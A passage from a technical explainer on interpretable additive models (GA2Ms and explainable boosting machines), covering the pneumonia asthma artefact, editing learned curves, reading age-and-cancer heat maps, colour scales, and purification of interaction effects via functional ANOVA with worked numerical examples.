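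The count curve adds the same amount for a given step, whichever disease causes it. A disease that is less deadly than the typical one on the list then needs a negative term to bring the total back down. A negative contribution for chronic lung disease could therefore mean "less dangerous than most of the other nine", with no unusual treatment involved. The split is also partly arbitrary, because adding 0.1 per disease to the count curve and subtracting 0.1 from all ten disease terms leaves every prediction unchanged, which is an exact case of concurvity. The asthma pattern has better support because the old rule compared asthma patients with the general population, and chest pain is not in the count. Still, readers should look at the count curve before interpreting the sign of any of the ten disease terms.

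### Repairing the term

The easiest repair is to set the asthma term to zero. Because the term is centred, deleting it barely changes the average prediction. A history of asthma then affects the prediction only through the step on the count curve. This stops the model from favouring asthma patients for discharge, but it may still underestimate their risk at home. In the invented example, zero would be 0.89 too low for estimating that risk.

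An expert can instead redraw the term so that asthma gets a positive contribution, but it is hard to choose the number. The table has three candidates, +0.89, +0.46 and +0.19, each assuming different care, and none of them can be found in the model's data. Test accuracy can't be used to choose either. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so, as Caruana points out, a model that gives asthma a negative contribution scores better on them. The right edit for an admission rule will usually lower the measured accuracy.

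An experiment could find the number by sending some asthma patients home at random, but Cooper and colleagues (1997) rule out such a trial as unethical. Caruana says the same of collecting "correct data for asthma" in a slide from *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017). Existing outpatient records are only a partial substitute, because doctors chose who went home, and presumably chose the mildest cases. Differences in local practice might help. The researchers who collected the smaller dataset picked Pittsburgh and Boston partly because doctors there seemed to manage patients differently. But its 2,287 patients would include few with asthma, and even fewer who died.

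Cooper and colleagues (1997) propose a more acceptable trial, which would randomly choose which doctors can use the model's predictions. If those doctors sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the other doctors' patients, that would support using the model. The trial would test the whole model in use, but it would not provide a value for any single term.

The third repair, dropping the asthma feature and refitting, is the least reliable, although it seems the cleanest. The asthma patients are still in the data, with their unusually good survival, so the model will use any other features that help identify them, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. Here the remaining features can identify them perfectly, because subtracting the nine other diseases from the disease count leaves 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else.

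Suppose the asthma term had lowered the log odds by 0.3. Without it, the model could lower the count curve by 0.3 for each disease counted and add 0.3 to each of the nine remaining disease terms. A patient with only diabetes would get −0.3 from the count and +0.3 from diabetes, which cancel out. A patient with only asthma would get −0.3 from the count and nothing to offset it. The predictions would be exactly the same as before, but no plot would be labelled asthma. Boosting in small steps might not find this exact solution, but it could move a long way towards it.

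This is why Caruana advises keeping suspect features in the model, letting it "become as biased as it can be" and editing the terms afterwards. If asthma has its own term, most of its effect should appear there, where someone can see and remove it. The advice works best when no other feature carries the same information. In the pneumonia data, one would also have to remove or recompute the disease count.

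After any of the three repairs, one can check the result by comparing the predicted risk of asthma patients in the test set with that of patients who have similar test results but no asthma. If the asthma patients' predicted risk is still lower, another term is producing the effect.

### Editing in practice

Changing a curve requires little more than changing numbers in a lookup table. Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022), a program that lets users move, flatten or smooth part of a curve and immediately see how the model's accuracy changes. Seven data scientists tried it and found it easy to use, and physicians used it to examine models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. These trials are evidence that people can edit curves with the tool, but not that patients would do better with the edited models. Doctors can also disagree about which terms to delete.

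*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) fits an EBM to 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model predicts lateral spreading, in which wet ground loses its strength during the shaking and slides sideways. Shallow groundwater should make this more likely, but the model gave a negative contribution to sites where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and only two of them had spread. The researchers suspect that an unrecorded factor, such as soil type, had protected the others.

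They replaced the curves for groundwater depth and strength of shaking with smooth S-shaped ones that go only in the direction expected from physics. They drew the curve for distance from the river by hand, as a step. They also added the two S-shaped curves together, rescaled the sum, and edited three heat maps in the places where they differed most from the result. This puts single-feature effects back into the heat maps, so the edited model counts some of the effect of groundwater and shaking twice.

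Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. One of those 109 sites was 90 metres from the river and shook hard but did not spread. Editing the heat map for distance and shaking changed its contribution there from −3.7 to +3.2. Hsiao and colleagues accept the error because how the model reaches its predictions is now consistent with physics.

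Their trade-off is harder to defend than the asthma edit. The asthma model's test score is suspect because the model is meant to change the treatment that produced the good outcomes. Nobody treated the ground at Christchurch, so the edit makes predictions less accurate for sites like those. The edited model might do better in another region with different soil, but the test can't show this because all the sites came from the same earthquake. A surprising curve is a good reason to investigate, but justifying an edit also requires explaining how the model's intended use differs from the data.

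### The Table 2 fallacy

Even if every patient had received the same treatment, the asthma term would not measure how dangerous asthma is. Epidemiologists call the general problem the Table 2 fallacy, a name from Westreich and Greenland (2013). The second table of a medical paper often lists the coefficients of a single regression, and readers tend to interpret each one as the effect of its factor on the outcome. But a model built to isolate one factor's effect may adjust for the wrong variables for estimating another's.

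The pneumonia model adjusts each term for the other 45 features, which for asthma include breathing rate, wheezing, and blood levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide. If asthma kills people partly by making it harder to breathe, the model attributes much of that harm to the breathing terms, and the asthma term gets only what is left. That remainder can be negative even if patients with asthma get no special treatment. Among equally breathless patients, some of those with asthma may be breathless because of their asthma, while those without it may have a more severe infection.

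The timing of the measurements makes this worse. The database records the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some "admission" findings were measured after treatment began. Adjusting for them can remove part of the treatment's effect as well as part of the disease's.

Age comes before the diseases in the causal order, so their terms take up part of its effect. Estimating the full effect of age would mean leaving those diseases out of the model. Estimating the effect of heart failure would mean keeping age in, because older people are more likely to have heart failure and to die for other reasons. No single model can give both estimates, yet the curves for age and heart failure appear side by side in the same format and on the same axis.

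Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves causally, even though clear plots make it tempting. They say the jumps in the age curve could come from overfitting, or from correlations and interactions with other features, including unmeasured ones. They claim only that the model helps people see patterns in the data and raises questions that need further analysis.

They apply this caution unevenly. They asked about treatment when asthma and lung disease had negative contributions, but they describe the positive contribution for cancer as clear and explain it by the disease and its therapies. That explanation may well be right, but if doctors treated pneumonia less aggressively in patients with terminal cancer, this would also raise the cancer term, and its plot would look just as sensible.

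## The age and cancer heat map

The pneumonia model has a term for cancer alone and another for age and cancer together. The second term is one of the model's ten heat maps, and one of the five that Caruana and colleagues print. The vertical axis is the patient's age, from 20 to 100, and the horizontal axis is cancer. Colour shows the extra contribution in log odds, on a scale from −0.2 to +0.5.

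The cancer axis runs from −1 to 1 with a tick every half-unit, but only 0 and 1 correspond to patients, because Cooper and colleagues list the feature as "has cancer", no or yes. The heat map therefore effectively has two columns, and neither shows how common cancer is. A bright cell for young patients with cancer means that the model adds risk for such a patient, and the cell would look the same whether the data included five of them or five hundred.

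Caruana and colleagues report that risk among patients with cancer is highest for the youngest and declines with age, while among patients without cancer it rises "as expected with age". They call this a classic interaction effect and think it probably comes from the difference between childhood and adult cancers, since an 18-year-old with cancer probably developed it as a child and was never cured.

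That describes the colours accurately, but it may be wrong about which patients are most likely to die, because each colour represents only part of a patient's total.

### Adding a cell to its two curves

The total for any patient is

total = baseline + age curve + cancer term + heat map cell + all other terms

A 40-year-old and an 86-year-old who both have cancer and are otherwise alike have the same baseline and cancer term, so these cancel when we compare their totals. The age curve adds 0.62 more for the older patient. The younger patient's total is higher only if their heat map cell exceeds the older patient's by more than 0.62, and the whole printed scale spans just 0.7. Even if the younger patient's cell were at the top of the scale, the older patient's would have to be below −0.12.

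The table shows this calculation for four patients. The baseline and age contributions come from the 2015 paper. The cancer term and heat map cell values are illustrative because the paper gives them only as plots, but +0.50 is the top of the printed scale. All other terms are zero.

| Patient | Age curve | Cancer term | Cell | Total, with baseline −2.197 | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
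| 40, cancer | −0.27 | +0.45 | +0.50 | −1.517 | 18.0% |
| 86, cancer | +0.35 | +0.45 | −0.01 | −1.407 | 19.7% |
| 40, no cancer | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −2.527 | 7.4% |
| 86, no cancer | +0.35 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −1.897 | 13.0% |

The 40-year-old with cancer has by far the brightest cell but a slightly lower probability of death than the 86-year-old with cancer. The bright cell means that cancer makes more difference to the younger patient. Cancer raises the log odds by 1.01 at age 40, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7, and by 0.49 at age 86, which multiplies them by about 1.6.

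The full comparison also includes the heat map for age and breathing rate, which has a scale from −0.2 to +0.3. Two patients with the same breathing rate but different ages are in different cells of that map, which could widen or narrow the gap between them by up to 0.5. The paper does not show the other five heat maps, some of which may also involve age. The published plots are therefore not enough to tell whether the youngest cancer patients have the highest total risk.

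The cells alone are enough to calculate how much the effect of cancer differs between two ages. In the table, subtracting the no-cancer cell from the cancer cell gives 0.51 at age 40 and −0.01 at age 86, a difference of 0.52, which is also the difference between 1.01 and 0.49. Unlike the value of a single cell, this difference doesn't depend on how the model divides its effects between the curves and the heat map, because any effect of age alone or cancer alone cancels out in the subtractions.

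### Why the two columns go in opposite directions

Because each row of a pure interaction has a weighted average of zero, and each age has only two cells here, one cell determines the other. If p is the share of patients of that age who have cancer, then

p × f(cancer) + (1 − p) × f(no cancer) = 0

f(no cancer) = −f(cancer) × p/(1 − p)

The two cells must have opposite signs at every age, unless both are zero. If the cancer column goes from positive in the young to negative in the old, the no-cancer column must go from negative to positive. A rise among patients without cancer can therefore be just an arithmetic consequence of the fall among patients with it.

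The formula also gives the size of the mirror image. Suppose the table describes 1,000 patients aged 40, of whom 20 have cancer, and 9,000 aged 86, of whom 1,000 have it. At age 40, p is 0.02, so a cell of +0.50 for the cancer patients requires only −0.01 for the others. In a two-by-two map, the columns must also average zero, so the size of each cell's value is inversely proportional to the number of patients in it (20 × 0.50, 980 × 0.0102, 1,000 × 0.01 and 8,000 × 0.00125 all equal 10). The strongest colour is therefore always in the cell with the fewest patients. The published map covers many ages, so this rule is not exact there, but rare combinations still tend to get the strong colours.

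The mirror image becomes much stronger if every cell gets equal weight regardless of how many patients it contains, an option that *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* also considers. The same four predictions would then give cells of +0.13, −0.13, −0.13 and +0.13, and the values in the no-cancer column would rise as steeply as those in the cancer column fall.

Caruana and colleagues centred the 2015 map only as a whole and do not report its row and column averages, so it is unclear whether the map meets the condition for a pure interaction. However, the algorithm pushes the map towards opposite signs for people of the same age with and without cancer. As Caruana's slides describe, it freezes the curves before fitting pairs to the remaining error. Once the age curve fits well, the errors at each age roughly cancel. If the model predicts too few deaths among 40-year-olds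 with cancer, it must predict slightly too many among the other 40-year-olds, and the heat map corrects the two groups in opposite directions.

Still, this arithmetic produces only a small rise when cancer is uncommon. For a cell of +0.5 to force a cell of −0.2 beside it, 29% of patients of that age would need to have cancer. If the no-cancer column on the published map changes colour noticeably, a more likely cause is an ordinary age effect that the age curve missed. GA2Ms can leave such single-feature effects in their heat maps. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* moved all of them out of the heat maps of a GA2M for intensive care deaths. The age curve hardly changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which takes part in many interactions, changed significantly. The age result is mildly reassuring for the pneumonia model, though it comes from different patients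 and heat maps.

Under either explanation, the evidence that older patients are at higher risk is in the age curve, and the no-cancer column doesn't add to it. If the no-cancer column contains some leftover age effect, the cancer column contains the same leftover, which partly offsets the fall there. Removing it from both columns would make that fall steeper.

### Is the interaction real, and is it about childhood cancer?

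The logistic regression from the 1990s also includes the pair of age and cancer. Its developers tested every pairing of the important features with age or gender, along with some combinations from a decision tree, and kept those that were significant at the 0.05 level, which left nine pairs. Of the five heat maps that Caruana and colleagues print, only this one shows one of those nine pairs.

If the candidates were the 20 features in the final model, there were about 37 pairings with age or gender. About two would pass a 0.05 test by chance, but seven passed. So there is a fair chance that the interaction between age and cancer reflects something in the data, and a method very different from boosted trees also found it. But the two models learned from the same 9,847 patients, so a chance pattern among the few young cancer patients could have produced the interaction in both. Cooper and colleagues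 also do not print the coefficient, so readers cannot tell from their paper whether cancer mattered more in the young or in the old.

New patients would be a better test of the pattern. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) describes a scoring rule that its developers derived from 14,199 inpatients, evidently the same ones as in the GA2M data, and then checked against 1991 data on 38,039 others. Those later records would suit this test, and there are nearly four times as many of them as the GA2M had for training.

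The childhood explanation is harder to test. The age axis shows the patient's age on admission with pneumonia, not when the cancer began. A 60-year-old who has had cancer since childhood is in the same cell as a 60-year-old diagnosed last month, and none of the 46 features records the type of cancer or the date of diagnosis. Childhood cancer is a reasonable guess for an 18-year-old but a weaker one for a 35-year-old. Differences in treatment or type of cancer might explain the pattern equally well. Younger adults with cancer may be more likely to receive intensive chemotherapy, which weakens the immune system, while more of the cancers in 80-year-olds may grow slowly and do little to worsen pneumonia.

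The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Suppose cancer adds exactly eight percentage points to the probability of death at every age, taking young patients from 5% to 13% and old patients from 20% to 28%. In percentage points there is no interaction. In log odds, cancer adds 1.04 for the young and only 0.44 for the old, because a given number of points is a larger change in log odds when the starting probability is low. A log-odds heat map of these patients would have a bright cell for the young with cancer, which the scale would explain without any fact about childhood tumours.

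*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* contains a mathematical version of the same puzzle. The product of two features has an interaction, but its logarithm has none because it is the sum of the two features' logarithms. The claim that cancer matters more in the young therefore needs to specify a scale. It holds on both scales in the four-patient table, where cancer adds 10.6 percentage points at age 40 and 6.7 at age 86, but those numbers are illustrative. Whether it holds on both scales for the real patients is an open question. A hospital deciding whom to admit would probably care more about the percentage points.

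### The missing error bars and patient counts

The pneumonia model's curves have error bars, but its heat maps have none. Caruana and colleagues also left out the histograms of patient numbers for lack of space, although they would include them in a deployment.

These omissions matter most for the young patients with cancer, because the whole interpretation depends on them. Cooper and colleagues divided the patients into ten age bands of roughly equal size, the youngest of which ends at 39, so about a tenth of the patients, or some 985 in the training set, were under 40. If 2% of these had cancer, as in the example above, the model had about 20 such patients to learn from. At a death rate of 18%, fewer than four of them would have died, and the standard error of their log odds would be about 0.58, which is more than the +0.50 at the top of the colour scale. With five times as many patients,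 the standard error would still be 0.26.

Separate histograms for age and cancer would not reveal this problem. A reader who saw that 10% of patients were under 40 and 10% had cancer might multiply the two and expect about 100 young cancer patients. The true number would be much smaller if cancer is rarer in the young. Only a count for each cell, or at least for each combination of age band and cancer, shows how much data each colour is based on.

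Heat maps are also likely to be more uncertain than curves. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, some curves became more jagged when the researchers moved the single-feature effects out of the heat maps. The predictions did not change, so the jaggedness must already have been in the heat maps. The researchers conclude that tree-based models tend to learn noisy interactions and that restraining these could make predictions more accurate. In the pneumonia model, all ten heat maps together added only 0.003 of AUC, so a cell that covers 20 patients could be badly wrong without visibly affecting the score.

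The 100 resampled fits used for the curves' error bars also give 100 values for each cell of the heat map. A second heat map could show the standard deviation of each cell's values, or the original could fade the cells that vary most. These standard deviations would probably understate the uncertainty, as the curves' error bars do. Fang and colleagues derived intervals to replace resampling, but only for functions of a single feature, so they do not apply to the heat map.

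### Reading values from colours

People read heights more easily than colours, and studies of colour scales suggest that even a good scale leads to many errors. *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* (2022) proposes a scale that gave the best result when people read extreme values, with 71% correct answers, compared with 69% for a rainbow scale. Viridis, a popular scale that runs smoothly from purple through green to yellow, was significantly worse than the others for reading values, but it was the only scale that led to no errors in another part of the study. These percentages may not carry over to heat maps of contributions, because weather data can span far larger ranges than 0.7.

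Colour scales can also lead people to read values too high or too low. *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles of DMRI* (2018) reports a test in which people judged values on coloured tubes from brain scans. Shades of grey gave the lowest accuracy on average. With a rainbow scale whose colours were equally bright, more than half of the answers were too high in every part of the range. Answers were slightly too low with one diverging scale, in which two colours meet at a neutral middle. A second diverging scale, from cool to warm colours, produced no clear bias.

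Reda's *Rainbow Colormaps* describes the evidence against rainbow scales as "mixed and, at times, even contradictory". The scales have a bad reputation partly because hues have no natural order and colour-blind viewers have trouble with them. The lecture slides for the University of Washington's *CSE442 Color* cite one experiment in which rainbows were poor for comparing values and another in which scales with easily named colours helped people tell distributions apart. Much depends on the task, and none of these experiments tested whether people can add the value of a coloured cell to values from two curves, as readers must do here.

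For data that run from negative through zero to positive, Koop (2020) recommends a diverging scale in his lecture slides. Contributions are of this kind, so a diverging scale suits them, provided that its neutral colour is at zero. Software that simply stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest will put the neutral colour somewhere else. The five heat maps in the 2015 paper have these ranges:

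| Heat map | Colour scale | Width | Middle of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and breathing rate | −0.2 to +0.3 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Age and cancer | −0.2 to +0.5 | 0.7 | +0.15 |
| Breathing rate and blood urea nitrogen | −0.1 to +0.15 | 0.25 | +0.025 |
| Blood urea nitrogen and glucose | −0.3 to +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.10 |
| Blood urea nitrogen and sodium | −0.3 to +0.6 | 0.9 | +0.15 |

If a diverging colour scale ran from the lowest value in the age and cancer map to the highest, a cell of +0.10 would get a negative colour, and a reader would mistake a small increase in risk for a decrease. Running the scale from −0.5 to +0.5 prevents this because it centres neutral on zero, although the strongest negative colours then go unused.

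The ranges also differ so much that the same colour represents different contributions in different maps. With the colours spread evenly over each range, a contribution of +0.15 gets the strongest colour in the map of breathing rate and blood urea nitrogen but a middling one in the age and cancer map. Unlike the curves, which share a vertical axis, the heat maps have no common scale. A shared range from −0.6 to +0.6 would make the five maps comparable, but the weakest would use only about a fifth of the colours and look almost blank. This would fairly reflect its importance but make its pattern hard to see.

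Three of the four cells in the table of patients, those at −0.01, −0.01 and 0.00, would look the same on any of these scales. A reader would see one bright cell on a plain background and could not tell that the background cells have opposite signs.

### One line per group

Because cancer has only two values, a line plot can replace the heat map without losing any information. Age goes on the horizontal axis and the contribution in log odds on the vertical axis, with one line for patients with cancer and another for patients without. Caruana and colleagues draw even yes-or-no features as graphs because up means higher risk, down means lower risk, and the distance moved is the size of the change. This is a good reason to plot the age and cancer pair as lines too.

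It is better to add the age curve and the cancer term to the heat map cells than to plot the cells alone. With the values from the table of patients, the line for people with cancer would then go from +0.68 at age 40 to +0.79 at age 86, and the line for people without it from −0.33 to +0.30. Both lines rise, but a heat map of the same model would show the cancer column falling by 0.51, and a reader could easily conclude that older cancer patients are safer than younger ones. The line plot shows the interaction as the gap between the lines, which narrows from 1.01 to 0.49. This gap is the effect of cancer at each age, and it doesn't depend on how the model splits effects between curves and heat map.

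Lines also have room for error bars, and a small histogram below each would show that few of the young patients have cancer. The error bars have to be calculated for the sum, by adding the age curve, the cancer term and the cell in each resampled fit and then measuring how much the totals vary between fits. Combining the three terms' separate error bars would give the wrong answer, because a fit that puts more of an effect into the age curve tends to put less of it into the cells. Error bars for the gap between the two lines can be calculated the same way, using the difference between the lines in each fit.

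Once the terms are added together, a reader can no longer see how much of each line comes from age alone, and someone who wants to edit the cell values needs to see the terms separately. A line plot also works less well for two continuous features, such as blood urea nitrogen and sodium. It would have to show a line for each of a few sodium levels, perhaps low, normal and high, and would miss any unusual pattern between those levels that a heat map would show.

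## Two heat maps for the same model: California house prices

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* includes a model that predicts the median house price in each California district, using data from the 1990 US census. The model's original heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive houses in the Pacific Ocean. Purifying the heat map moved single-feature effects into the curves for latitude and longitude. This removed the expensive patch of ocean without changing any of the model's predictions.

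The paper traces the patch to the Los Angeles and San Francisco metropolitan areas. Both are expensive, but California runs diagonally, so they share neither a latitude nor a longitude. The likely mechanism is that the original heat map had a band of high values along Los Angeles's latitude and another along San Francisco's longitude. The two bands cross in the open ocean, where their values add up. In this invented version, each band adds $50,000 and the cells are in thousands of dollars:

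| | San Francisco's longitude (122° W) | Los Angeles's longitude (118° W) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's latitude (38° N) | San Francisco: 50 | Nevada: 0 |
| Los Angeles's latitude (34° N) | Pacific Ocean: 100 | Los Angeles: 50 |

The table contains no interaction, even though the ocean cell is the brightest. Moving west adds 50 at either latitude, and moving south adds 50 at either longitude, so two curves could reproduce the whole table.

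The fitting method made such leftovers likely. The researchers used XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, and let each tree split twice. A tree that splits on latitude and then on longitude adds its entire output to the heat map for that pair, including any part that depends on latitude alone.

### AND and OR

Two yes-or-no features can combine through AND, where the outcome needs both features, or OR, where either is enough. The two conditions in an earlier example that were harmful only together are a case of AND. The pure heat maps for AND and OR have the same pattern with opposite signs, even though the two rules look quite different. The following table shows this when all four combinations of the features are equally common.

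| | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AND**, total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline and curves | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Heat map | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| **OR**, total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline and curves | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Heat map | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

AND and OR have the same curves, at +0.25 for patients who have the feature and −0.25 for those who don't. Only the baseline (0.25 for AND, 0.75 for OR) and the sign of the heat map differ. Both heat maps follow the pattern of XOR ("exclusive or"), which separates patients with exactly one of the features from the rest.

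The preprint of *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* writes AND as −0.25 times XOR, and OR as +0.25 times XOR, plus the curves and baseline. These formulas give the right total in all four cells if XOR is +1 when the features differ and −1 when they agree. The conference version swaps the AND and OR labels, so its formula for OR gives 0 to someone who has only feature A. The paper also calls the two interactions identical, which is true only if one ignores the sign. The sign matters because each feature has more effect under AND when the other is present, and less under OR.

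Without purification, a heat map shaped like AND and one shaped like OR can belong to the same model. The three versions below all give +0.25 to someone with exactly one of the features and −0.25 to everyone else.

| Version | Baseline | Each curve, yes / no | Heat map: both | One only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-shaped | +0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR-shaped | −0.75 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
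| Pure | 0 | 0 / 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that feature A raises risk in the first version, lowers it in the second and makes no difference in the third.

Continuous features have the same problem. The formula X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ seems to contain two straight-line effects and an interaction, but it equals (X₁ + 1)(X₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to be all interaction. If the features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the first form and all of it in the second.

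This ambiguity can also affect how researchers interpret experiments. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) simulated pairs of gene variants to test whether random forests can detect interactions, and the results looked discouraging. In their "interaction only" pattern, the outcome changes only in people with both variants, a logical AND. After purification with equal weights, each variant in this pattern has an individual effect of 0.5. In their "synergistic" pattern, each variant has an individual effect of 1.5, but the pure interaction is exactly as strong. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* therefore interprets the results more optimistically, as showing that when interactions are equally strong, the forests tend to find the ones whose features also have large individual effects.

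### How purification works

The procedure for a single heat map has four steps:

1. Calculate the weighted average of each row. Subtract it from every cell in the row, and add it to the row feature's curve at that value.
2. Do the same for each column, using the other feature's curve.
3. Check the rows again, because changing the columns can upset them. Repeat the first two steps until every row and column averages zero.
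4. Centre the two curves and add what was subtracted to the baseline.

Each step takes an amount from one term and adds it to another that applies to the same cases, which is why the predictions don't change. With equal weights, the invented map of California needs only one pass:

| | Original | After the rows | After the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 50 | +25 | 0 |
| Nevada | 0 | −25 | 0 |
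| Pacific Ocean | 100 | +25 | 0 |
| Los Angeles | 50 | −25 | 0 |

The row averages are 25 and 75, and subtracting them leaves column averages of +25 and −25. After centring, Los Angeles's latitude contributes +25, San Francisco's longitude contributes +25, and the baseline is 50 higher. The heat map is blank, as it should be for a table without an interaction.

But the total for the Pacific is still 50 + 25 + 25 = 100, the highest of the four. Purification has corrected the interaction heat map, but the model would still predict a high price for a house in the ocean.

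Applying this procedure to every term of a model gives the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. It splits a function into a constant and the effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on, with each part averaging zero along each of its features. For models with larger terms, the procedure starts with the largest and adds their averages to the smaller terms. If the features are independent, the variance of the predictions divides exactly among the parts. In the AND example, the two curves and the heat map each account for a third of the variance.

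### Which weights to use

The paper describes three sets of weights. Uniform weights treat every cell as equally common, and observed weights are the number of training cases in each cell. Smoothed weights are the sum of the two, which is much like adding one imaginary case to every cell.

The invented map shows how much this can matter. Suppose the data include 100 districts in San Francisco, 100 in Los Angeles and none in the Pacific or Nevada. With observed weights, only the two cities count, so both row averages are 50. Subtracting them leaves the cities at 0, Nevada at −50 and the Pacific at +50. The column averages are now 0, so the procedure stops, and the Pacific is still the brightest cell.

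An empty cell doesn't affect the averages, so nothing pulls its value towards zero. Real heat maps have many more cells, which limits the problem, but leaving cells without data blank is still safest.

With smoothed weights, each city would have a weight of 101 and each of the other two cells a weight of 1. The ocean's value then falls slowly to zero. It is +48.5 after the first pass and +46.7 after the second, and takes about 100 passes to fall below 1. The paper offers a proof that each iteration at least halves the amount left to move, but this example shows that this isn't true for all weights. In the paper's own tests, almost everything moved in the first iteration, probably because the weights were uniform or random, which made the features close to independent, whereas latitude and longitude in California are strongly correlated.

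The choice of weights can also reverse the sign of a curve. Suppose treatment A raises the log odds of death by 1 in patients with condition B and lowers them by 1 in everyone else, and that doctors give it regardless of B. If half the patients have B, the two effects cancel and the curve for A is flat. If 80% have it, the average effect of A is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and if 20% have it, −0.6. All three curves are correct averages for their own populations. Two hospitals could therefore purify the same model with their own patients and get curves that slope in opposite directions. Weights also matter in the gene variant example, where the effect of the first variant in the "interaction only" pattern would be 0.1 instead of 0.5 if only one person in ten carried the second.

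The researchers argue that the right weights are those of the true population, which nobody knows exactly. Those weights are reasonable for describing average effects among the people the model will be used on. Uniform weights are harder to justify because they give a combination that never occurs as much influence as a common one.

Even the term "functional ANOVA" is ambiguous when features are correlated. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) defines the effect of a feature's value as the average prediction among cases with that value, so it includes the effects of correlated features. In the additive model X₁ + X₂, suppose both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. When X₁ rises by 1, X₂ rises by 0.5 on average, so the curve for X₁ has a slope of 1.5, as does the curve for X₂. Together the curves count the shared part twice, so the heat map includes a correction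 of −0.5(X₁ + X₂).

Enouen and Liu call this a redundant interaction, and their training method produces such terms automatically by masking parts of the model during training. The purification procedure described above would leave the same heat map blank. When comparing "purified" plots from different software, it helps to check which definition each program uses.

### Effects on real models

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* also tests the procedure on data about COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use in bail decisions to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained one set of models to predict actual reoffending and another to imitate the score. Purification changed the single-feature effects considerably, and made the two-split XGBoost model's effects more like those that other additive models had learned.

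The evidence on signs is less clear. The paper first says that the choice of weights occasionally changes the sign of an effect, but later says that it changes only the strength. It also reports that many effects in a model it calls XGB have the opposite sign from those in the purified models. The paper defines XGB as the version whose trees split only once. Such a model has no interactions to purify, so if the label is right, the reversed signs must come from some other difference in how the models were fitted.

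In the intensive care models, purification barely changed the age curve in the GA2M but did change it in the two-split XGBoost model. For blood urea nitrogen, a blood test related to kidney function, the shape of the purified curve near a value of 50 depended on the weights, so a doctor looking for a threshold there could reach different conclusions from the same model.

GA2Ms change less because they fit their pairs only to the error left by the curves. If the curves fitted as well as possible, that error would contain almost no single-feature effects. In practice, boosting stops before the curves reach that point, so each of the many heat maps that involve blood urea nitrogen can contain a little of that feature's own effect.

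### What the software does by default

Sources disagree about whether fitting an EBM includes purification. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues, 2023) describes purification as a crucial part of EBM fitting. But InterpretML documents it as a separate function that requires users to supply a heat map's values and weights. CRAN's *Package {ebm}*, an R interface to the software, lists no option for it among its training settings.

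The release history also suggests that purification is not automatic. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers moved the purification function from a research folder to the general utilities in June 2024, and the release notes up to July 2025 do not mention making it part of training. The notes for the March 2026 version, in NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), do not mention this either. It is therefore safer to assume that an InterpretML heat map may contain some single-feature effects.

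A user can check whether a heat map is already pure by running the function, which returns the pure heat map, the single-feature effects it removed and a constant. If the removed effects are close to zero, the original map was already nearly pure. Otherwise, the user has to add them to the curves and the constant to the baseline, because replacing the heat map alone would change the predictions. Since November 2022, InterpretML has stored the training weights for every cell of a heat map, so observed weights are readily available.

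Some other programs, such as *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021), purify the model before plotting it. *NODE-GAM* builds a GA2M from a neural network, which learns the curves and pairs together.

### The same effects on another scale

Purification does not settle whether two features interact, because the answer depends on the scale of the prediction. Suppose two features each add 1 to the log odds and their heat map is blank. This table converts the totals to probabilities for two baselines:

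| Baseline log odds | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Extra effect of having both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10.0% | 23.1% | 45.0% | +8.7 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | −8.1 points |

Each feature adds exactly 1 to the log odds in every case, but its effect on the probability depends on the baseline. From a baseline log odds of −2.2, one feature alone raises the probability by about 0.13, while both together raise it by 0.35, more than twice as much. From even odds, both together raise it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Someone looking only at probabilities could conclude that the features reinforce each other in low-risk patients and overlap in high-risk ones.

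This is the reverse of the age and cancer example, where an effect that was constant in percentage points produced an interaction in log odds. A blank heat map in log odds means only that the odds ratios multiply. A hospital that wants to know which patients have the largest rise in probability cannot read that from the heat map and has to convert the totals to probabilities.

The paper's example of a product and its logarithm shows the same thing without probabilities. If X₁ and X₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their product is

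X₁X₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(X₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(X₂ − 0.5) + (X₁ − 0.5)(X₂ − 0.5)

The last part is the pure interaction. Its value is +0.25 or −0.25 at the corners of the heat map, the same as for AND, and fades smoothly to zero in between. The logarithm of the product, log X₁ + log X₂, has no interaction.

To check that purification handles this correctly, the researchers applied it to a mixture of the two:

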